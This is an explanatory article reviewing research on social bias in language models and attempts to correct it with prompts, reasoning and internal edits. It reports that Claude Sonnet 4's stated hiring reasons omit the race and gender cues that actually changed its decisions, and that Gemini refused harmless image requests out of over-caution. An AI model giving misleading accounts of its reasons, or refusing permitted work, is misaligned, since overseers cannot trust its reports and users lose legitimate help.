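Suppose there are eight career words and eight home words. If the model gives Ben seven career words and one home word, and Julia the rest, the score is 7/8 + 7/8 − 1 = 0.75. An even mix gives 0, and a complete reversal of the stereotype gives −1. The test needs only the model's answers, so researchers can use it on commercial models whose internals they cannot inspect. Bai and colleagues tested eight post-trained models, including GPT-4, and found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, although the models looked unbiased on standard tests.

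The prompt doesn't describe Ben or Julia, so a model that has to divide 16 words between them will probably use whatever pattern it has learned. A person who knew the stereotype and rejected it might do the same to get through an odd task. The score shows that the model has learned the association and still uses it in this task after post-training, but not that it would use it to choose a manager. Bai and colleagues recognised this and added a second test, in which the model makes a decision about two people, such as which to recommend for a clerical job and which for a supervisor's job. These decisions often followed the stereotypes as well.

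Psychologists have argued for years about how well the original test predicts what people do. In 2013, Oswald and colleagues combined many studies and found that scores predicted racial and ethnic discrimination only weakly.

Messi Lee and Calvin Lai measured effort in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, by counting the tokens in those steps. In results from November 2026, most of the five models used more tokens when the task paired groups with words that went against a stereotype than with words that fit one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, did the reverse. Lee and Lai linked this to how much of its reasoning dealt with bias and stereotypes.

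The case of Claude shows why the length of a model's reasoning is hard to interpret. A model may write more about a counter-stereotypical pairing because that pairing is rare in its training text, and less familiar tasks tend to take more steps. Pairing insects with pleasant words could lengthen the reasoning for the same reason, without any prejudice. A model may also write more about a stereotypical pairing because it stops to consider whether the pairing is offensive. The token count alone therefore cannot show whether a model is prejudiced, though it is better evidence that the model processes the two kinds of pairing differently. It also does not show whether extra reasoning makes the final answer fairer.

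### Which results predict unequal decisions?

Abdullah told Smith that ordinary tests of a model's output will miss dialect bias, because the bias is in the probabilities of words. Whether those probabilities affect anyone depends on how software uses them. Suppose a model that screens applications for a flat can answer only "accept" or "reject", and gives "reject" a probability of 40% for an application in African American English and 35% for the same application in standard English. If the software always picks the more likely word, it accepts both applicants. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, the applicant who wrote in African American English is five percentage points more likely to be rejected. If there is only one flat and the software ranks applicants by the probability of "accept", the applicant who wrote in standard English always gets it.

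Direct comparisons tend to reveal more bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models score 12 stereotypical traits from 1 to 5 for the tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used. The bias was stronger when a model saw both versions of a tweet together than when it rated each one separately.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found something similar with models that take spoken input. The researchers asked for advice in different accents, and a language model scored the helpfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Over 2,880 scores, accent had no statistically significant effect, partly because so many replies scored 3. When the judge compared replies to two accents directly, the advice for speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the time and lost to the advice for every other accent. The replies tied in 88% of comparisons of respectfulness,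 so a test for rudeness would have found almost no difference. A forced choice can magnify a difference too small to matter to a user, but it is the realistic test for a company that ranks applicants, because ranking means comparing them with each other.

The kind of task matters at least as much. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, played recordings of different people saying the same words to 12 audio models, which then did five open-ended tasks. For gender, the score for each attribute of the answers is:

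100 × ½ Σ |P(answer | man's voice) − P(answer | woman's voice)|

The score is the percentage of answers for one group that would have to change to match the other group's. If a model suggested cooking to 60% of women and 20% of men, and hiking to everyone else, the score would be 40. The accent scores compare each of six groups of speakers with the average of all six. The table shows the average over the 12 models.

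| Task | Gender | Accent (406 speakers) | Accent (24 speakers, 400 sentences each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 14.0 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| Writing a story about a person | 12.1 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Guessing what a shopper will buy | 10.6 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Casting an actor | 6.1 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Reviewing a job candidate | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The highest single score was 46, for the hobbies that a model called DeSTA suggested to men and women. That score means 54% of the answers overlap, although Lin and colleagues describe the two distributions as barely overlapping. Chance also pushes these scores above zero, especially when there are few recordings per group. With the 406 speakers, for example, one model's accent score of 16.4 for hobbies was not statistically significant.

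A model's bias in one task did not reliably predict its bias in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the second-largest gender gap in hobbies (20.2) but no reliable gap in candidate reviews. Voxtral-Mini-3B had a much smaller gap in hobbies (4.9) and a small but reliable one in reviews.

The low scores for candidate reviews are only mildly reassuring. In the larger group of speakers, one of the 12 models showed a reliable accent gap in reviews, but in the smaller group, which had far more recordings, seven did. The recordings also contained neutral sentences and a set paragraph rather than answers to interview questions. A model may give everyone much the same review when the answers are irrelevant, which would hide a bias that could affect the choice between two good candidates.

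*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) came closer to a real interview by having models evaluate written answers with and without signs of a foreign accent. About half of the models showed no significant accent bias. The paper calls Llama 3.3 70B the most biased because it had the smallest p-value. But a p-value measures how surprising a difference would be if it were due to chance, so even a small difference can produce a tiny p-value if it is consistent. All the models marked down answers with hedging phrases such as "I think". An employer might defend that as a preference for confident candidates, but an accent has no bearing on whether an answer is right.

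A review of 27 studies with 4,576 participants in six countries found that people consistently favoured job candidates with standard accents, according to SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists. Some models may therefore discriminate less by accent than the human interviewers they would replace. To find out, an employer would need to have both assess the same interviews and compare whom they choose.

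## What prompts and extra reasoning can and cannot correct

An employer who uses a commercial language model usually cannot retrain it, but can add a sentence to the prompt telling it to ignore an applicant's accent, race or gender. Such an instruction is the easiest kind of debiasing, and often the only kind available to someone who doesn't control the model.

### What an instruction changes

An instruction such as "do not discriminate" adds to the context from which a model predicts the next word, but does not change the model's parameters. The passages that changed Wieszcz-XIX's spelling worked the same way. A modern chat model has also learned in post-training to follow instructions, and its training corpus includes text in which people identify and avoid stereotypes, so the instruction makes such answers more probable.

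An instruction has limited effect because the old associations remain in the model's parameters. The model has to recognise that the instruction applies. If it treats "she be working" as careless English rather than a dialect, a rule against racial discrimination may not change how it judges the writer. The rest of the prompt, which may include a long résumé, a job description and an employer's account of its culture, can also weaken the instruction's effect. A company can put the instruction in its product's hidden prompt, but anyone who uses the same model without that prompt gets the original probabilities.

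### Early successes

Borchers and colleagues found in 2022 that instructions did not remove bias, but models trained on human feedback soon gave better results. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli, Askell and colleagues tested Anthropic chat models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked each question plainly, then with a request to avoid bias and stereotypes, and then with a further request to reason about how to do so before answering.

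On BBQ questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, larger models relied on stereotypes more than smaller ones unless they were instructed not to, but they also responded better to that instruction. In the largest model, the instruction alone reduced the bias score by about 43%, and the instruction and the reasoning step together reduced it by about 84%. More training on human feedback lowered the score further.

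A second test asked models to fill in a pronoun for someone in a given occupation, such as a nurse. Without an instruction, the probability of a female pronoun correlated at about 0.6 with women's share of the occupation. When the researchers asked the largest model to avoid stereotypes and reason first, the correlation fell to about zero, mostly because the model chose "their". When they gave it the actual percentage of women in each occupation and asked it to match those figures, the correlation rose to nearly 1. The same model could produce either result, and Ganguli and colleagues took no position on which was better.

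In the third test, the model overcorrected. It had to advise a law professor on whether to admit a student to a popular class, based on the student's test score, grades, sex and race. Without an instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. With the instruction and the reasoning step, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student.

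The results depended heavily on the amount of feedback training. With the instruction alone, the model favoured white students by 15 points after 50 training steps, treated both groups equally at about 600 steps, and favoured Black students by 10 points after 1,000. Ganguli and colleagues note that some institutions may want to favour a disadvantaged group where the law allows it. But the instruction in the prompt was that the recommendation should not depend on race, so favouring either group went against it.

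Later that year, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, ran a much broader swap test on Claude 2.0. They used a language model to write 70 scenarios, including loans, visas, job offers and organ transplants, in which "yes" was always good for the person. They varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts. They compared the model's log-odds of "yes", log [P(yes)/P(no)], for each other profile with those for a 60-year-old white man. A difference of +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

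Without an instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. Several instructions greatly reduced both kinds of discrimination. One of the best told the model that the profile included protected characteristics only because of a technical quirk, and that it should decide as if the profile did not include them. This left an average difference of about 0.15 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 54%. The model's decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with its original ones, so it was not giving everyone the same answer.

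The same difference in log-odds changes a probability less when that probability starts near 0% or 100%, as with OLMo 3's odds ratios. For example, if a person's race adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a "yes", a 50% chance rises to 62%, but a 95% chance rises only to about 97%. A test in which almost everyone succeeds can therefore make a model look fairer than it would be in a selective competition.

Tamkin and colleagues described each person in about a paragraph. They warned that longer documents, such as résumés, might give different results.

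### A hiring test with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested anti-bias instructions using real résumés from information technology workers. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs that warned against favouring any group, even with good intentions.

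The simple version of the test gave the model little information about the employer. The realistic version added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers website. The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for Black candidates than for white candidates with the same résumés. A negative number means the model favoured white candidates. The figures are averages over the four instructions, calculated from the study's raw results.

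| Model | Simple prompt | With details about Meta | With details about Meta and an internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | Not tested |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

The models also tended to favour women, though usually by a smaller margin. The researchers found similar biases when they used descriptions of General Motors and Palantir. Meta's description included passages about diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour minority candidates, but removing those passages made little difference.

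Part of the increase in the racial gap came from lower acceptance rates. GPT-4o accepted about 75% of candidates with the simple prompt and 59% when the prompt included the details about Meta. If race had the same effect on the log-odds in both cases, the lower acceptance rate would have widened the gap by only about 30%. The gap grew almost sixfold, so the added text must have made the model respond more strongly to race.

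Every prompt included an instruction, so the study cannot show whether the instructions reduced the bias, increased it or had no effect. They were probably not the only cause of the preference for Black and female candidates, since Claude 2.0 had shown similar preferences without any instruction. The results do show that none of the four instructions made the models reliably fair.

The best instruction also differed between models. When the prompt included the details about Meta, GPT-4o had the smallest racial gap of its four results (1.3 points) with the short legal reminder, while Claude Sonnet 4 had its largest (11.3 points) with the same reminder. Gemini 2.5 Flash had its largest gap, also 11.3 points, with the long instruction that warned against favouring a group. An employer would have to test an instruction on the model and prompt it planned to use, and test again after changing either.

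Removing names from the résumés did not solve the problem. The researchers replaced them with membership of a college alumni network, using Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, to suggest a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory to suggest a white one. Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 12B each favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by about 7.6 points. An edit aimed at race and gender removed most of this gap, which suggests that race was a major part of it, although a college can also suggest prestige or a particular education.

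That edit changes the model's internal representations while it runs, moving them to a midpoint between the groups. Karvonen and Marks derived it from a separate set of invented scenarios, yet it worked on real résumés. In every setting, it brought the average racial gap below 2.5 points. Results varied more for individual instructions, and with one, Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points after the edit.

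The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.5 points or less for two models, 1.1 points for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. It changed some models' acceptance rates as well. Gemma 3 12B accepted 54% of candidates before the edit and 67% after it. Raising the rate for white candidates to match the rate for Black candidates would have brought the total to only about 59%, so the edit must have done more than close the gap. Most employers could not use the edit on a commercial model, because they have no access to the model's internals.

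### Essays in informal English

Instructions can also fail when the group cue is part of the work the model is judging. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two models graded the answers from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

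The rewriting made little difference in mathematics and programming. In essays, Llama 3.3 70B deducted an average of 1.90 points for informal language and 1.35 for non-native phrasing, while Qwen 2.5 72B deducted 1.20 and 0.90. This is probably because a model can check the solution to an equation separately from the prose around it, whereas an essay's argument is harder to separate from its wording. The rewriting may also have made some arguments less clear, which would make lower marks partly fair. Like Karvonen and Marks, Jadhav and colleagues did not test the models without the instruction, so they could not measure how much it helped.

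Measured bias does not always depend on how a question is worded. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measured how models' decisions in moral dilemmas changed when the prompt revealed something about a person's identity. The researchers repeated part of the test with three other wordings of the question on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1, and the overall pattern of bias remained. This suggests that a measured bias can be stable across wordings. The researchers did not reword an anti-bias instruction, so the result does not show whether the effect of such an instruction is also stable.

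### Asking a model to review its own answer

In self-debiasing, the model itself has to find and correct the bias. In one method, the model answers a question, then answers again after a prompt to remove any bias. Another compares the probability of each possible next word with and without a preceding description of biased text, and avoids words that the description makes more likely. Neither method requires retraining, but both assume that the model can recognise bias.

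*Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three older models. Llama 2 7B was good at identifying biased answers, but it also labelled more than 90% of unbiased answers as biased. A model like this can't reliably review its own answers, because it would change ones that were already right.

The researchers then tried three methods on BBQ: asking models to review their answers, adding a short phrase about bias, and asking for step-by-step reasoning. "Unknown" is correct only when the text doesn't contain the answer.

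| Model and method | Correct when the text lacks the answer | Correct when the text gives the answer | "Unknown" when the text gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, plain question | 36% | 77% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B, self-review | 42% | 68% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B, added phrase | 90% | 17% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B, reasoning | 85% | 37% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 79% | 89% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5, self-review | 87% | 65% | 31% |
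| GPT-3.5, added phrase | 93% | 53% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning | 98% | 71% | 27% |

All three methods made these two models choose "unknown" more often, whether or not it was the right answer. If the text says that the grandson was struggling with the phone, answering "unknown" is wrong and doesn't prevent a stereotype. After reviewing its answers, Llama 2 7B chose "unknown" less often, which improved its results when the text gave the answer and worsened them when it didn't.

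A common way of scoring BBQ can hide this. For questions whose answer is in the text, the bias score excludes "unknown" responses and measures how many of the rest fit a stereotype. The added phrase therefore improved Mistral 7B's bias score from 4.7% to 3.1%, even though its accuracy on those questions fell from 77% to 17%.

These models are weak by current standards, and Ganguli and colleagues found that their own models stayed accurate when the text gave the answer. Asking for fairness therefore does not always make a model evasive, but a developer who looks only at the bias score may not notice when it does.

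### What extra reasoning changes

The steps a reasoning model writes before it answers give it more context, including anything it writes about stereotypes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, published in February 2026, measured the effect with the word-pairing test that Bai, Wang and colleagues developed. The researchers tested 15 stereotypes, running each test 50 times with and without reasoning. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype.

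| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The result for Claude is the best evidence that reasoning itself can help, because the researchers used the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, and only switched its reasoning on or off. For GPT, they compared GPT-4.1 with o3, a separate reasoning model, so differences in training could explain some of the drop. Llama 3.3 70B had no built-in reasoning mode, so they asked it to think step by step. Turning on Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in reasoning mode barely changed its score, so reasoning alone is not enough to reduce this kind of bias.

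The effect of reasoning also depended on the stereotype. Across all the models, reasoning reduced bias most in associations between race and guilt, then in those between gender and careers. It had almost no effect on associations with skin tone. The researchers suggest that words such as "dark" and "light" have many uses unrelated to people, so a model may not recognise that pairing them with good and bad words is a test of prejudice.

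A second experiment supports the idea that recognition matters. It used neutral words, such as "restore" and "cause", that tend to occur in good or bad contexts. Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any of the models. If reasoning weakened learned associations in general, these scores should have fallen too. A better explanation is that some models use their reasoning to apply rules about prejudice that they learned in post-training. This also fits Lee and Lai's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning often dealt with bias.

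A résumé is harder to recognise as a test of prejudice than a list that pairs racial groups with guilt. In Karvonen and Marks's tests with details about Meta, asking models for a sentence or two of reasoning before they decided cut the racial gap in acceptance rates from 8.4 percentage points to 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 6.6 to about 4 for GPT-4o. When the researchers then told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, the gaps rose to 7.4 points for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4o. With one of the four instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of white ones.

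The researchers searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no case in which a model mentioned race or gender as a reason. They then looked closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which had a separate reasoning mode and favoured Black and female candidates by 10–11 points in one setting. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

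In one pair, the model recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" because her technical skills from government work would transfer to a private company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military. Either explanation would look reasonable to a manager who saw only one of them, so checking a model's reasoning can't replace a swap test.

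### When treating groups alike is wrong

A model can also apply an anti-bias instruction too broadly. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) uses 16,000 questions to test whether models can tell when a difference between groups matters. In the United States, for instance, a shop that bans hats may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Half the questions call for different answers for different groups.

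The researchers tried four published debiasing prompts on three of the larger models they tested, and in almost every case the models became worse at recognising relevant differences. On factual questions, a model might correctly say that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it when told to be fair. Other questions depended on values, such as whether a stereotype about Muslims does more harm than the same claim about atheists, so a lower score on those does not necessarily mean the model was wrong.

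Wang and colleagues also tried prompts that encouraged models to notice group differences. The models then recognized more real differences but also treated groups differently when they should not have. The researchers concluded that no single prompt was likely to enable a model to recognize when a difference matters.

Google ran into this problem publicly in February 2024, with its Gemini chatbot's new feature for making pictures of people. Earlier image generators had often shown chief executives as white men and angry men as Black. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI responded in July 2022 by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests. Gemini seemed to do something similar. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explained that Gemini rewrote each request before passing it to a separate image model, Imagen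 2, though Google had not confirmed that the rewriting included an instruction about diversity.

A request for "someone walking a dog" leaves the person's race open, so a varied set of pictures is a sensible response. But NBC Los Angeles recalled that when a user asked for a German soldier in 1943, Gemini produced racially diverse soldiers. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. In one test described by The Washington Times (2024), its reply included the claim that such a picture might reinforce harmful stereotypes.

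Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature, amid complaints (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The next day, Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning involved a hidden prompt, further training or both, so the case is not certain evidence about prompts. It does show that a diversity rule can produce wrong images when a system applies it without checking whether the request calls for it.

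The episode left open whether image generators can show more diverse people without falsifying history. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the problem in other image generators, using 756 descriptions of groups who took part in historical events. They compared the racial groups in each picture with the historical record. Without an instruction to show diverse people, DALL-E 3 was right about whether a racial group was present 65% of the time. Adding either of two such instructions lowered this to about 56%.

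The researchers then had a language model check Wikipedia for who had taken part in the event and add that information to the request. Accuracy rose to 69% with the diversity instructions still in place, slightly better than with no instruction. These figures are approximate because a program judged race from the generated faces and GPT-4o compiled the historical answers. People who checked a sample of those answers found about 93% correct. The improvement still suggests that much of the inaccuracy came from missing context.

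In August 2024, Google began letting Gemini generate people again, using the newer Imagen 3, according to *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (Axios, 2024). The company credited technical improvements, better tests and clearer product principles. Looking up facts can help when a user requests a picture of a German soldier in 1943, but a request for "a nurse" has no historical record to match, so someone still has to decide what range of people the pictures should show.

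## What editing a model's internal representations can remove

A prompt leaves a model's learned associations in place. Someone with access to the model's internals can instead try to delete an association from the numbers the model computes as it reads. Karvonen and Marks narrowed the racial gap in their hiring test this way. Researchers first tried this approach on word vectors.

### A direction for gender

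A word vector is a list of numbers that gives a word's position in a space with hundreds of dimensions, just as two numbers give the position of a point on a page. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives an arrow from "he" to "she". The arrow from "man" to "woman" points in a similar direction. If many such arrows are nearly parallel, their shared direction corresponds to gender, and a word's position along it shows how strongly the word is associated with women or men.

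In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for a gender direction in word vectors of 300 numbers each, computed from Google News articles. Simple arithmetic on these vectors produced the analogy in the title. The differences between paired words, such as "man" and "woman", were not exactly parallel, partly because some words have more than one meaning, as in "to grandfather a regulation". The researchers therefore calculated the single direction that best accounted for the differences within ten such pairs.

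The formula for removing that direction from a word's vector w is:

w' = w − (w·g)g

Here g is the gender direction, scaled to length one. The product w·g, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, measures how far w extends along g. For example, if g = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (2, 1), then w·g = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the part of w along g is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves w' = (0.8, −0.6), which has no part along g because w'·g = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The part of w at right angles to g is unchanged.

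Bolukbasi and colleagues applied the formula to neutral words such as "nurse" but not to words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen". They acknowledged that this distinction was partly subjective. They then placed each neutral word at equal distances from both words in pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather".

The edit changed the vectors' completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" from "nurse" to "physician". American raters judged 19% of the vectors' top 150 analogies to be gender stereotypes before the edit and 6% after it. The edited vectors did about as well as the originals on standard tests of word meaning.

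### Stereotypes without the gender direction

Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, recovered most of the stereotypes from the edited vectors. They took the 500 words most associated with women and the 500 most associated with men before the edit, and used a program to sort them into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit and about 50% for random sorting.

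They also trained a classifier on 1,000 edited words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original gender association 88.9% of the time, down from 98.3% before the editing. A second debiasing method, from Zhao and colleagues, was designed to confine gender to one number in each vector, which users could then drop. The classifier was still right 96.5% of the time.

The reason is that removing one direction barely changes how similar most words are to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Imagine vectors in which the first number is the gender direction and the second reflects other things that stereotypically female jobs have in common in the text:

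| Word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (0.4, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| Receptionist | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| Captain | (−0.4, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |

The second number still separates the words into the same two groups. A program that learns from past hiring decisions could use such a pattern to favour men without using the gender direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed part of this problem. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. But their measure counted only the similarity that disappeared when they removed g, so it could not detect associations stored elsewhere in the vectors.

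Gonen and Goldberg's percentages describe the most strongly gendered words, and ordinary words would be harder to classify. Some of the strongly gendered words, such as "breastfeeding" and "mums", were not stereotypes. Even so, the results show that a score of zero along the gender direction is poor evidence that the stereotypes are gone.

### What concept erasure guarantees

Later methods, known as concept erasure, use many examples labelled with the trait instead of a few word pairs. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess at predicting a trait such as gender if and only if every group has the same average representation. A linear predictor multiplies each number in a representation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant, so its average score for a group is the score it would give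 the group's average representation. If the averages for women and men are identical, every linear predictor gives both groups the same average score.

The projection formula makes the averages equal if g points from one group's average to the other's, because the difference between them then lies entirely along g. LEACE uses a slanted version of this projection that changes the representations as little as possible. Its guarantee holds exactly for the data used to calculate the edit, and only approximately for new data.

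Even when two groups have the same average representation, a nonlinear predictor may be able to tell them apart. Suppose one number in a representation is always 0 for men, and is −1 for half of women and 1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both groups, but the square is 0 for every man and 1 for every woman. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trained nonlinear predictors on BERT representations after erasure. Even with the best of the earlier erasure methods, these predictors identified gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points more often than chance.

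Nonlinear methods can get closer to complete erasure. Akbari and colleagues reduced their predictors' performance to roughly chance with a method that changes the representations in many small steps. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, removed almost all information about gender from GloVe vectors. However, erasure was more complete when they kept fewer dimensions, which leaves less room for other information.

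*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that erasure can in principle prevent any predictor from recovering a trait while preserving all other information, provided that the other information is statistically independent of the trait. If the two are associated, some of the other information also reveals the trait, so no method can fully erase the trait and fully preserve everything else. This is usually the case with gender, which is associated with people's jobs, among many other things.

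### Equal averages can hide unequal treatment

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies. They erased gender from BERT's representations and used a linear classifier to identify each person's job. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified women's and men's jobs fell from 0.198 to 0.084, where 0 means no gap in any job. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158, even though the average representations of women's and men's biographies were still equal.

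The guarantee covers the averages over all women and all men, but the gap is between women and men in the same job. In an invented example, 90 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men are nurses, and the rest are engineers. A perfect score for "is a nurse" would be 1 for nurses and 0 for engineers, so women would average 0.9 and men 0.1. One way to make the averages equal is to subtract 0.4 from every woman's score and add 0.4 to every man's.

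| Group | Original score | Score with equal averages |
|---|---|---|
| 90 women who are nurses | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10 women who are engineers | 0 | −0.4 |
| 10 men who are nurses | 1 | 1.4 |
| 90 men who are engineers | 0 | 0.4 |

Both groups now average 0.5, so the score alone no longer helps a linear predictor identify gender. But among nurses, the score now separates women from men perfectly, which the original score did not. Female nurses are also now close to male engineers, so a little noise would make the classifier confuse them.

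*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is general. If a job is associated with gender, and a representation keeps any linear information about the job, the average representations of women and men cannot be equal both overall and within each job. A developer has to choose which kind of equality to aim for, or give up the linear information about jobs.

### No representation is fair for every task

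A more ambitious plan is to clean a representation once and then let anyone use it for any decision. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that this cannot work in general. One of their theorems concerns two different yes-or-no tasks on the same population, where the two groups have unequal success rates in at least one task. No representation can then meet both of these conditions:

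- It contains enough information for perfect predictions on both tasks.
- Every classifier that anyone could build from it has equal error rates for the two groups on both tasks.

For example, suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay a loan, and in each group, half of those who would repay and half of those who wouldn't would pass a driving test. If the representation allows a classifier to predict repayment perfectly, someone could misuse that classifier to decide who gets a driving licence. It would wrongly approve 60% of the bad drivers in the first group and 40% of those in the second.

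The theorem rules out a guarantee of fairness against every user, including a malicious one, but it doesn't show that every use must be unfair. A classifier that predicted each outcome perfectly, for example, would have an error rate of zero for both groups. Someone who controls how a system uses a representation can therefore do more to make the results fair than someone who publishes it for others to use.

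Lechner and colleagues also considered a weaker aim, equal selection rates. They proved that no representation that allows any meaningful decision can guarantee equal rates for every possible pool of applicants. This matters because a bank branch may have a very different pool from the one in the designer's data. They also proved that deleting a piece of information can make decisions less fair, depending on what other information remains, so removing more is not always safer.

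*Fair Representation* (2021) argues that a representation can limit unfairness on several measures at once, even when the tasks it will be used for are unknown. Exact fairness on all of them is possible only when the measures do not conflict.

### A direction for expertise

A direction in a chat model can correspond to something more specific than gender. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction that represents a user's expertise. They averaged a model's internal representations of statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for beginners' statements. A prompt's expertise score is its position along the resulting direction.

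The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with 2,000 questions about 20 occupations. The score generally rose when the user claimed to have a job relevant to the question, as it should. It also shifted when they changed only the user's stated race, gender or income. These shifts did not always follow familiar stereotypes. Gemma-2-2B gave white and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

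The answers showed few matching changes. Fuentes and Mueller measured the answers' reading level, using sentence length, syllables and uncommon words. It barely changed with the user's race or gender, but users with high incomes tended to get more complex answers than users with low incomes. But two answers can be equally complex even if one gives much worse advice, so the race and gender shifts may have had effects that this test missed.

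The researchers then ran a version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring test with 111 résumés. They moved the models' representations along the expertise direction and recorded how often each model recommended hiring the candidate.

| Model | Moved towards "novice" | Unchanged | Moved towards "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

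Because the researchers changed the direction themselves, this is good evidence that it can affect decisions, but not that race or gender affected hiring through it. Without the intervention, neither the hiring rates nor the expertise scores differed significantly by race or gender in this task, although the paper's main text suggests that the scores did. The intervention was also large. For Gemma-2-2B, it moved a representation by five times the average gap between the expert and novice statements. A small shift caused by a candidate's name could have far less effect.

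The direction may not represent the same thing in every model. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, and shifting the model's internal representations along directions for collaboration and adaptability also changed its decisions.

Results from three models, each with at most about 9 billion parameters, show that a model's internal representations can differ by group even when a particular test of its answers finds no difference. These results cannot show how common this is, whether much larger models do the same, or whether an internal difference will eventually harm someone.

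### What a model loses

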